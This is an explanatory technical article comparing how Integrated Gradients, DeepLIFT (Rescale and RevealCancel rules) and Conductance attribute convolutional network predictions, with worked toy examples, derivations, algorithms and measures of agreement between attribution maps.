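# How Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Conductance explain convolutional networks, and when they agree

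## What an attribution method is asked to do in a convolutional network

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Conductance explain single predictions of a neural network. Each takes one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's score for the class "reflex camera", and divides that output among parts of the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents Integrated Gradients, which gives every pixel a score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which can score pixels or units inside the network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units and calls the result conductance.

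Users often run more than one attribution method and are reassured when the results match. A match may mean that both methods have detected something real about the network, but it may also result from how the methods work, regardless of what the network has learned. Distinguishing these cases requires terms for describing first the network and then the scores.

### From an image to a class score

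GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, is a convenient example because Integrated Gradients and Conductance were both tested on it. Its input is a 224 × 224 pixel colour image with three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results form a new grid, the filter's feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), to every value, turning negative values into zeros and leaving the rest unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the maps, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The filters of the next layer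 take all the feature maps of the previous layer as input, so they respond to combinations of the patterns that layer detected.

The maps get smaller and more numerous with depth. In GoogLeNet, which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced, block 3a outputs 256 feature maps of 28 × 28 units, and block 4a outputs 512 maps of 14 × 14. At the end, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the network averages each of its last 1,024 maps to a single number, and a linear layer turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

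Attributions depend on whether the user chooses to explain the logit or the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, gives an example in which the sum of two inputs passes through a sigmoid, the two-class relative of the softmax. When both inputs are 0, the probability is 0.5. Raising the first input to 100 raises the probability to almost 1, and DeepLIFT attributes the whole 0.5 increase to that input. If the second input is also 100, the probability is no higher and each input receives 0.25, although the first input hasn't changed. If the user explains the sum before the sigmoid instead, the first input receives 100 in both cases. But when users explain logits, an input that raises every class's logit equally gets credit for each class even though it doesn't change any of the probabilities. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain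 the logit of the top class.

### Attributions, baselines and three different questions

An attribution is a list of signed numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one per input, where aᵢ is the contribution of input xᵢ to the output F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image classifiers they recommend a black image, which contains no objects and scores near zero for every class. The DeepLIFT paper calls the baseline the reference and suggests choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Changing the baseline changes the difference F(x) − F(x′) to be divided among the inputs, so two methods run with different baselines are explaining different quantities.

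An attribution divides one prediction into shares among the input features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this from the effect of an outside intervention on a feature. The shares support causal conclusions about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state.

An attribution method can divide a convolutional network's output among several kinds of parts. A user may want to know which pixels raised the logit for "reflex camera", which feature maps raised it, or which pixels raised it through one particular map. For a single layer, these attributions fit in a table with a row for every pixel value and a column for every feature map. Each cell holds the credit that runs from that pixel through that map, so the row totals are the pixel attributions and the column totals are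 the maps' attributions. A single column shows how much each pixel contributed through that map. Integrated Gradients gives the row totals. Conductance gives the cells, and its sum over pixels, the total conductance, gives the column totals. For a whole feature map, the user adds up the conductances of its units. DeepLIFT can produce scores for the rows or the columns, but it uses a different rule.

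Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter in block 3a of GoogLeNet whose conductance picked out glare in two different photographs, and another in block 4c whose conductance picked out red regions. A pixel map would have combined the contributions of these filters with those of all the others.

Two methods can be compared only where they score the same things. A list of 150,528 pixel scores and a list of 256 feature-map scores have no entries in common. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can be compared on pixels. Conductance can be compared with another method at a hidden layer, or at the pixels after the user sums its cells across the table's columns.

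### Why the gradient is not enough

The obvious candidate for a pixel's score is the gradient: the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. Standard software computes it for every pixel in one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues show with a one-line network why it fails as an attribution. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

with baseline 0 and actual input 2. At the baseline, f = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. As x grows from 0 to 1 the output climbs with slope 1. Beyond x = 1 the argument of the ReLU is negative, the ReLU stays at zero and f stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is therefore 1 and the gradient is 0. The only input there is has produced the entire rise, and the gradient gives it nothing.

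Saturation occurs when the output depends on an input but the gradient at the input's actual value is near zero. Removing inputs one at a time does not solve this problem. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network equivalent to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs at 1. Both gradients are zero. Resetting either input to 0 leaves y at 1 because the other input is sufficient, so single removals also give both inputs a score of zero. Resetting both inputs together lowers y to 0.

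This happens in GoogLeNet as well as in toy networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) took thirty random ImageNet photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero to its full value. The top class's probability flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. The softmax is not the only cause, since the logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too.

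The same paper examines one photograph of a reflex camera, which the network classified with probability 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.997. The usual objection to such tests is that the score might fall only because a blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data. The score did not fall here, so the example is fairly convincing, although it is only one picture.

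### Completeness and gradient times input

A natural repair is to demand that the accounts balance. An attribution is complete if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness is called summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT paper and efficiency in game theory. In the one-input example, it fixes the input's attribution at 1. With two inputs, it fixes only the sum. For y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the attributions (½, ½), (1, 0) and (5, −4) all add up to 1. For a GoogLeNet image, completeness is one equation in 150,528 unknowns. Two complete methods with the same baseline and target must agree on the total, so that agreement is not evidence about the network.

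Gradient times input is the simplest score intended to estimate how much each input contributes to the output. It multiplies each input value by the gradient at the actual input, giving xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it in their 2016 paper as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, so it implicitly uses an all-zero baseline. The equivalent at a hidden layer is gradient times activation.

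The estimate is exact for a linear function compared with a zero input, but in other cases it can be too low or too high. In the saturated example it gives 2 × 0 = 0, although the output rose by 1. It is too high for a single ReLU with a bias of −10, an example from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. At x = 11 the output is 1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 11. Similar errors occur when hidden units are scored by gradient times activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a network whose hidden unit doubles the input, y = 2x, and whose output is y capped at 1 (they print "max" where the cap needs "min"). At x = 1 the hidden unit has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0, so its score is 0, even though the whole output depends on that unit.

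### Sensitivity and contribution

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) explains that a pixel with a large gradient needs very little change to move the class score. The gradient is therefore useful for studying tiny adversarial changes to images, although it does not measure how much a pixel contributes to the score.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between gradients and contributions with two investments, x₁ and x₂, which grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would grow more in the second investment. If an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions relative to a baseline of zero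 are 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, which add up to the final capital of $115,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, which must be a mistake because the total would then be $106,000, but the ranking is the same either way.) The first investment produced most of the final capital, but the second has the better return, so contributions and gradients rank the investments in opposite orders.

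Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score local and global attribution. These terms can be confusing, because most of the literature calls any explanation of a single prediction "local", which includes both kinds.

The distinction between sensitivity and contribution explains some of the apparent conflict between methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared explanations of models trained on criminal-risk data with seven features. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. This is what we would expect if the first two methods measure sensitivity and the other two measure contribution.

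### How to measure agreement

When two methods share a target, a baseline and a set of units, researchers have several ways to measure how well the methods' scores match.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With ā and b̄ as the mean scores of the two maps, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks. Top-k overlap is the share of the k inputs with the largest absolute scores that the two methods have in common. Sign agreement is the share of inputs to which both methods give the same sign. Krishna and colleagues count an input only if it is also in both top-k sets.

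Five numbers are enough to distinguish these measures. Both maps below sum to 20, so both could be complete attributions of the same output.

| Input | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is 310/330, or 0.94, which most readers would call excellent. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. The top-3 overlap is perfect, because inputs 1, 2 and 5 have the largest absolute scores in both maps. The signs agree for one of the five inputs. The high Pearson correlation is due entirely to input 1, since the other four inputs have a correlation of −1.

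Even "Spearman correlation" is ambiguous. Some researchers rank scores by absolute size, as *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, which makes the two maps above correlate perfectly. Overlap has variants too. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses the Jaccard similarity of the top ten features, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If the lists share five features, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

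The measures also differ on real data, though usually by less. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, compares the predicted influence of internal features with their measured influence. For features in the model's text stream, the Pearson correlation is 0.76 and the Spearman correlation is 0.56. The predictions match the measurements closely for the strongest influences and less closely for the weaker ones, much as in the table.

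Agreement between methods also depends on the size of the units they score. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on the single pixels of ImageNet-type photographs, and one of 0.90 between two other methods that score whole image regions. They suggest that granularity may explain the difference, but the methods changed along with the units, so either could be the cause. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, using DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, on medical recordings with many channels. The two methods' scores correlated only weakly within most channels, but their rankings of the channels by overall relevance correlated very strongly. Krishna and colleagues do not use top-k measures for single pixels, because they consider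 a set of "top pixels" to have little meaning.

Proofs show when two methods must agree, regardless of what the network has learned. In other cases, the evidence comes from experiments that remove pixels or hidden units, tasks with a known answer, networks with scrambled weights, checks of baselines and other settings, and applied studies.

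## How each method computes its scores

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues give this one in an appendix:

a = ReLU(x₁ − 1), b = ReLU(x₂), g = ReLU(a − b).

The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, a = 2 and b = 1, so g = 1. At the baseline, a, b and g are all 0. A complete method must therefore divide an output of 1 between the inputs x₁ and x₂, or between the hidden units a and b. Since a raises the output and b lowers it, we expect positive scores for x₁ and a and negative scores for x₂ and b. Every method below gives these signs, but the amounts differ.

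### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the actual input can be near zero because of saturation. Integrated Gradients replaces it with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a black baseline, x′ + α(x − x′) is the photograph dimmed to a fraction α of its brightness. The integral is the mean gradient with respect to pixel value i over these dimmed photographs, and the factor in front is the difference between the pixel value and its baseline.

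In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues use the photograph of the reflex camera to motivate the average. At low brightness the gradients were large, and the largest lay on the camera. As the brightness rose, the region above the camera gained importance, but by then the gradients were close to zero. The gradient at full brightness describes only this last stage, in which the score hardly changes. They also speculate that dimmed images are suitable points to average over because more and more ReLUs switch on as the image brightens, so the line passes through most of the events that contribute to the prediction.

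The 2017 paper also gives a more formal reason to use the average gradient. Like the plain gradient, the average gradient depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network is built, but it never gives a score of zero to an input that alone changed the output, as the plain gradient can. It can also be computed without changing the network, using the gradient function in any deep learning library.

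Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, xᵢ − xᵢ′ doesn't depend on α, so each term of the sum becomes IGᵢ(x). Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

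The proof holds even though a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Along the line, the logit of a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces. The theorem applies to each piece, and the changes in the logit over the pieces sum to its total change.

The proof doesn't need a straight line either. For any smooth path γ(α) from the baseline to the input, the scores

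∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα dα

also add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. The choice of path changes how the total is divided, which matters for Conductance below.

In practice a sum over m points, called a Riemann sum, replaces the integral:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

The algorithm is:

1. Choose the output F to explain, the baseline x′ and the number of steps m.
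2. For each k from 1 to m, form the image x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network on each of these images and compute the gradient of F for every pixel value.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply each entry by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ by too much, increase m and start again.
6. To draw a map, add the three colour scores of each pixel.

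With m steps, Integrated Gradients takes m forward and m backward passes, however many pixels the image has. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The software that Koenen and Wright (2023) describe in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* uses 50 steps by default.

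For the network g, the points on the line from the baseline to the input have the form (3α, α). Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. With that convention, four steps along the line give the following values.

| α | x₁ | x₂ | a | b | a − b | g | ∂g/∂a | ∂g/∂b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
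| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Unit a switches on at α = 1/3. From there on, a − b = 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only when α is greater than ½. In the first half of the path both input gradients are therefore 0. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The scores are

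- x₁: 3 × ½ × 1 = 1.5
- x₂: 1 × ½ × (−1) = −0.5

and they sum to 1.

The four-step sum happens to be exact because two of the four points lie in the second half. With five steps, three of the five points do (α = 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so the scores become 1.8 and −0.6, which sum to 1.2. Step 5 of the algorithm would detect this 20% error. Individual scores can still be wrong when the total is correct, because errors with opposite signs can cancel.

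### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT doesn't use any intermediate images. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the actual input, and records the activation of every unit both times. If a unit t has the activation t⁰ on the baseline, then Δt = t − t⁰ is the change to explain. Suppose that the units x₁, …, xₙ together determine t. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t) such that

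Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

m(x, t) = C(x, t)/Δx.

It resembles a partial derivative, but it covers the whole jump from the baseline where a derivative covers an infinitesimal step. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers across layers with a chain rule. If the xᵢ feed into units yⱼ, and the yⱼ feed into z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

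For derivatives the chain rule is a theorem. For multipliers it is a definition, which Shrikumar and colleagues justify by showing that it preserves completeness. Multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over i:

Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) · Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) · Δyⱼ = Δz.

The inner sum equals Δyⱼ because the contributions from the xᵢ to yⱼ are complete, and the last equality holds because the contributions from the yⱼ to z are complete. So if contributions add up across each layer, they add up across the whole network. The remaining step is to choose multipliers for single layers.

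The Linear rule covers convolutional and fully connected layers. If y = β + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias β is the same for the baseline and the input, so it cancels in Δy and gets no contribution score.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. If y = f(x), all of Δy must come from x, so the multiplier is

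m(x, y) = Δy/Δx.

When Δx is almost zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

These two rules fix both failures of gradient times input described in the previous section. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's argument falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½, and the contribution of x is 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1, which equals the full rise in the network's output. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input of 11 raises the argument by 11 and the output by 1. The multiplier is 1/11, so the contribution is 1, whereas gradient times input gave 11. Gradient times input also jumps from 0 to about 10 as the input passes 10, while DeepLIFT's score rises continuously from 0.

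The algorithm is:

1. Choose the target, the baseline and the layer to score.
2. Run the network on the baseline and store every activation.
3. Run the network on the actual input and compute the change Δ for every unit.
4. Start at the target with a multiplier of 1 and move backwards. Multiply by the weights at each linear layer and by Δy/Δx at each nonlinearity, and add the results wherever several routes lead to the same unit.
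5. Stop at the chosen layer and multiply each unit's multiplier by that unit's Δ.

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues accept that Integrated Gradients also solves the saturation and threshold problems, but object to the extra computation needed for an accurate integral. For classifiers, they prefer to explain the logit. They subtract the mean of an input's contributions to all classes from its contribution to each class, so that an input that raises every logit equally scores zero.

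On the network g, the argument of the output ReLU, a − b, moves from 0 to 1, and so does the output. The multiplier of this ReLU is 1/1 = 1. The weights of a and b are 1 and −1, so their multipliers to the output are also 1 and −1. Stopping at the hidden layer gives

- a: 2 × 1 = 2
- b: 1 × (−1) = −1

with a sum of 1. To reach the inputs, continue through the hidden ReLUs. The argument x₁ − 1 moves from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while a moves from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. For b, the argument and the output both move from 0 to 1, and the multiplier is 1. The contributions of the inputs are

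- x₁: 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2
- x₂: 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1

which again sum to 1.

Integrated Gradients gave 1.5 and −0.5. Ancona and colleagues explain such differences. They prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule runs ordinary backpropagation with Δy/Δx in place of each nonlinearity's derivative, then multiplies the result by xᵢ − xᵢ′. DeepLIFT therefore averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages, while Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point of the path and then averages the products.

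Two ReLUs lie between x₁ and g. Integrated Gradients averages the product of their slopes along the path. They are on together for half of the path, so the average is ½ and the score is 3 × ½ = 1.5. DeepLIFT multiplies their separate average slopes, 2/3 and 1, so its score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. It gets 1 for the output ReLU because it compares only the endpoints of a − b. It doesn't use the values along the path of Integrated Gradients, where a − b first drops to −1/3 and is negative or zero until the halfway point.

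Because of Ancona and colleagues' result, a programmer can compute DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule by replacing the library's gradient for each nonlinearity with Δy/Δx and leaving the rest of backpropagation unchanged.

Neither rule covers max pooling, because its output depends on several inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient there, which gives all the credit to the unit with the largest activation, and list a better treatment as an open question. Koenen and Wright point out that the largest unit in a window often differs between the baseline and the input. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 0 on the baseline and 1 and 3 on the input. The maximum rises from 2 to 3, a change of 1. The gradient at the input selects the second unit, which changed by 3, so the contribution is 3 instead of 1 and completeness fails. Koenen and Wright's software therefore has an option to treat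 max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a further rule because Rescale can hide an input whose effect other inputs cancel. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

With i₁ = 3, i₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the ReLU's argument and output are both 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. i₁ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its score is 0. i₂ has a score of 1, which is the entire output.

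RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions to a nonlinearity separately. Let Δx⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to the argument x, and Δx⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The rule then divides Δy into

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)],

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)].

Δy⁺ is the effect of adding the positive part, averaged over adding it before and after the negative part, and Δy⁻ is the same average for the negative part. These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players, here the two parts. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), so the rule is complete. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part. Beyond what Rescale requires, DeepLIFT only has to keep the two parts separate and evaluate each nonlinearity at two more points.

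For min(3, 1), the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Then Δy⁺ = ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 − 3) = −0.5. The scores are 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for i₁ and 0.5 for i₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider the equal split correct because the minimum depends on both inputs, and they criticise Integrated Gradients for giving everything to the smaller one. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference somewhat subjective for this function. We think they are right, because each answer reflects a real feature of the function. A small change in i₁ leaves the minimum at 1, but setting i₁ to zero lowers it to 0.

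On the network g, the argument of the output ReLU starts at 0 and receives a positive part of 2 from a and a negative part of −1 from b. This gives

- Δg⁺ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.5
- Δg⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = −0.5

with multipliers of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and (−0.5)/(−1) = 0.5. The score of a is 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 1.5, the score of b is 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5, and the sum is 1.

Each hidden ReLU has only one input, which contributes positively, so nothing cancels and the multipliers are the same as under Rescale, 2/3 and 1. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 0.75 = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5 for x₂, and their sum is also 1.

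These scores equal those of Integrated Gradients, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the input is (4, 1), the output is 2 and the gradient is nonzero for two thirds of the path. Integrated Gradients then gives 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and −0.67, while RevealCancel gives 2.5 and −0.5.

RevealCancel also has a drawback in convolutional layers. If a ReLU's input is −3 on the baseline and the image adds contributions of 5 and −4, the input ends at −2. The output is 0 both times, so Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel assigns 1 to the positive part and −1 to the negative part, because the positive part alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that in a filter that works as a pattern detector, such activity below the threshold may be noise. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) reports that version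 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software used Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on fully connected ones by default. "DeepLIFT" in a publication can therefore refer to at least three calculations, including Rescale alone, RevealCancel alone and this mixture.

### Conductance

Conductance starts from the Integrated Gradients score of a pixel and splits it according to the hidden units through which the pixel affects the output. Take a hidden layer with units yⱼ that lies on every route from the input to the output. By the chain rule,

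∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Dhamdhere and colleagues substitute this sum into the formula for Integrated Gradients. The integral separates into one term per hidden unit, and the term for unit y is the conductance of input i through y:

Condᵢʸ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα,

with both derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′). The total conductance of the unit is the sum over all inputs,

Condʸ(x) = Σᵢ Condᵢʸ(x),

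and the conductance of a feature map is the sum of the total conductances of its units. Positive and negative units cancel in this sum, so a map can receive a score near zero even though some of its units matter a great deal.

The split doesn't change the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, so the total conductances of a layer are complete unless a connection skips the layer. When one does, as in residual networks, the layer's total is missing the credit that flows through that connection.

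Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed Conductance to replace two common measures of a hidden unit's importance. The activation of a ReLU is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raised or lowered the output. Gradient times activation fails under saturation, as in the earlier example of a unit 2x whose value the network caps at 1. Conductance gives that unit a score of 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the unit grows at a rate of 2, and the output follows it with slope 1 for the first half of the path, so the score is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1. They justify the exact formula by arguing that splitting Integrated Gradients by the chain rule is mathematically natural, but they don't claim to have proved that it is the only reasonable choice.

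The original computation was slow. It required several additional gradient operations in TensorFlow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar and colleagues removed the bottleneck in their 2018 paper by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral. Since xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate at which input i changes with α, the chain rule gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂y/∂xᵢ = dy/dα,

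and the total conductance becomes

Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα.

The pixels no longer appear explicitly. The formula adds up the changes in the unit's activation as the image brightens, and weights each change by the output's sensitivity to the unit at that moment. It has the form of a path method, with the hidden activations as the inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Neuron Integrated Gradients:

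1. Choose the target F, the baseline, the hidden layer and the number of steps m.
2. Run the network on the images x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 0, …, m and record the activation yₖ of every unit in the layer.
3. For each k from 1 to m, compute the gradient ∂F/∂y for every unit in the layer.
4. Multiply each gradient by the change yₖ − yₖ₋₁ and add the products over k.
5. Add the scores of the units in each feature map, and check that the layer's total is close to F(x) − F(x′).

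The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps m, as for Integrated Gradients, and one backward pass per step is enough for all the units in the layer. To show which pixels acted through one map, the user also has to set the gradient to zero for all other maps at each step and continue the backward pass down to the pixels. Repeating this for all 256 maps of GoogLeNet's block 3a would take 256 such passes per step.

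The table of values for g contains everything needed to calculate the conductances. Unit a changes by 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 over the four steps, and ∂g/∂a at the end of each step is 0, 0, 1 and 1. Unit b changes by 0.25 each time, and ∂g/∂b is 0, 0, −1 and −1. The total conductances are

- a: 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5
- b: −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5

and they sum to 1. The exact integral gives the same values, because over the second half of the path a grows at a rate of 3 and b at a rate of 1. All of the 1.5 comes from x₁ and all of the −0.5 from x₂, since a does not depend on x₂ and b does not depend on x₁.

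### Layer Integrated Gradients

There is a simpler way to apply Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer: treat the layer's activations as if they were the input and ignore the layers before it. Let y′ and y be the layer's activations on the baseline and on the actual input, and let G be the rest of the network, from this layer to the output. Layer Integrated Gradients gives unit j the score

(yⱼ − yⱼ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂G(y′ + α(y − y′))/∂yⱼ dα.

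The algorithm is the same as for Integrated Gradients, with y in place of x and G in place of F. After two full forward passes to find y′ and y, only the later layers run m times, so each step takes less computation than a step of Conductance. The completeness proof applies without changes.

For g, the straight line in the hidden layer consists of the points (a, b) = (2α, α). Along this line a − b = α, which is positive for α > 0, so the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b. The scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 1 × (−1) = −1 for b, which sum to 1.

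Conductance gave 1.5 and −0.5 for the same two units because its path through the hidden layer bends. As the input grows from (0, 0) to (3, 1), b starts to rise at once, but a stays at zero until x₁ exceeds 1. The hidden activations therefore go from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3), and then to (2, 1). The output ReLU stays at zero until a and b are both 0.5, so the first 0.5 of each unit's rise adds nothing to its score. As a result, a's score is 0.5 lower than under layer Integrated Gradients, and b's is 0.5 higher.

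Every point on the bent path is a set of activations that the network produces for some dimmed version of the input. The straight line can include other points, such as its midpoint on g, (1, 0.5), which none of the points (3α, α) produces. In a deep network, a point on the straight line may not correspond to any image. However, the scores of layer Integrated Gradients depend only on the later layers and the two sets of activations, which is convenient for studying those layers alone.

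### Internal influence

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes a different score for hidden units, called internal influence. The user selects a layer, a quantity to explain and a distribution of inputs. A unit's influence is the partial derivative of the quantity with respect to that unit, averaged over the distribution. If the distribution is a single image, the score is the gradient for that image. If it is all images of cats, the score describes how the unit affects the quantity across the class.

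Dhamdhere and colleagues compare Conductance with the version that spreads the distribution evenly along the line from the baseline to the input:

IntInfʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα.

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses the same even distribution along a line to study a language model. Unlike total conductance, the formula omits the scaling factor dy/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes. On g, both units have nonzero gradients for half of the path, so a has an influence of 0.5 and b has an influence of −0.5, which sum to 0 although the output rose by 1.

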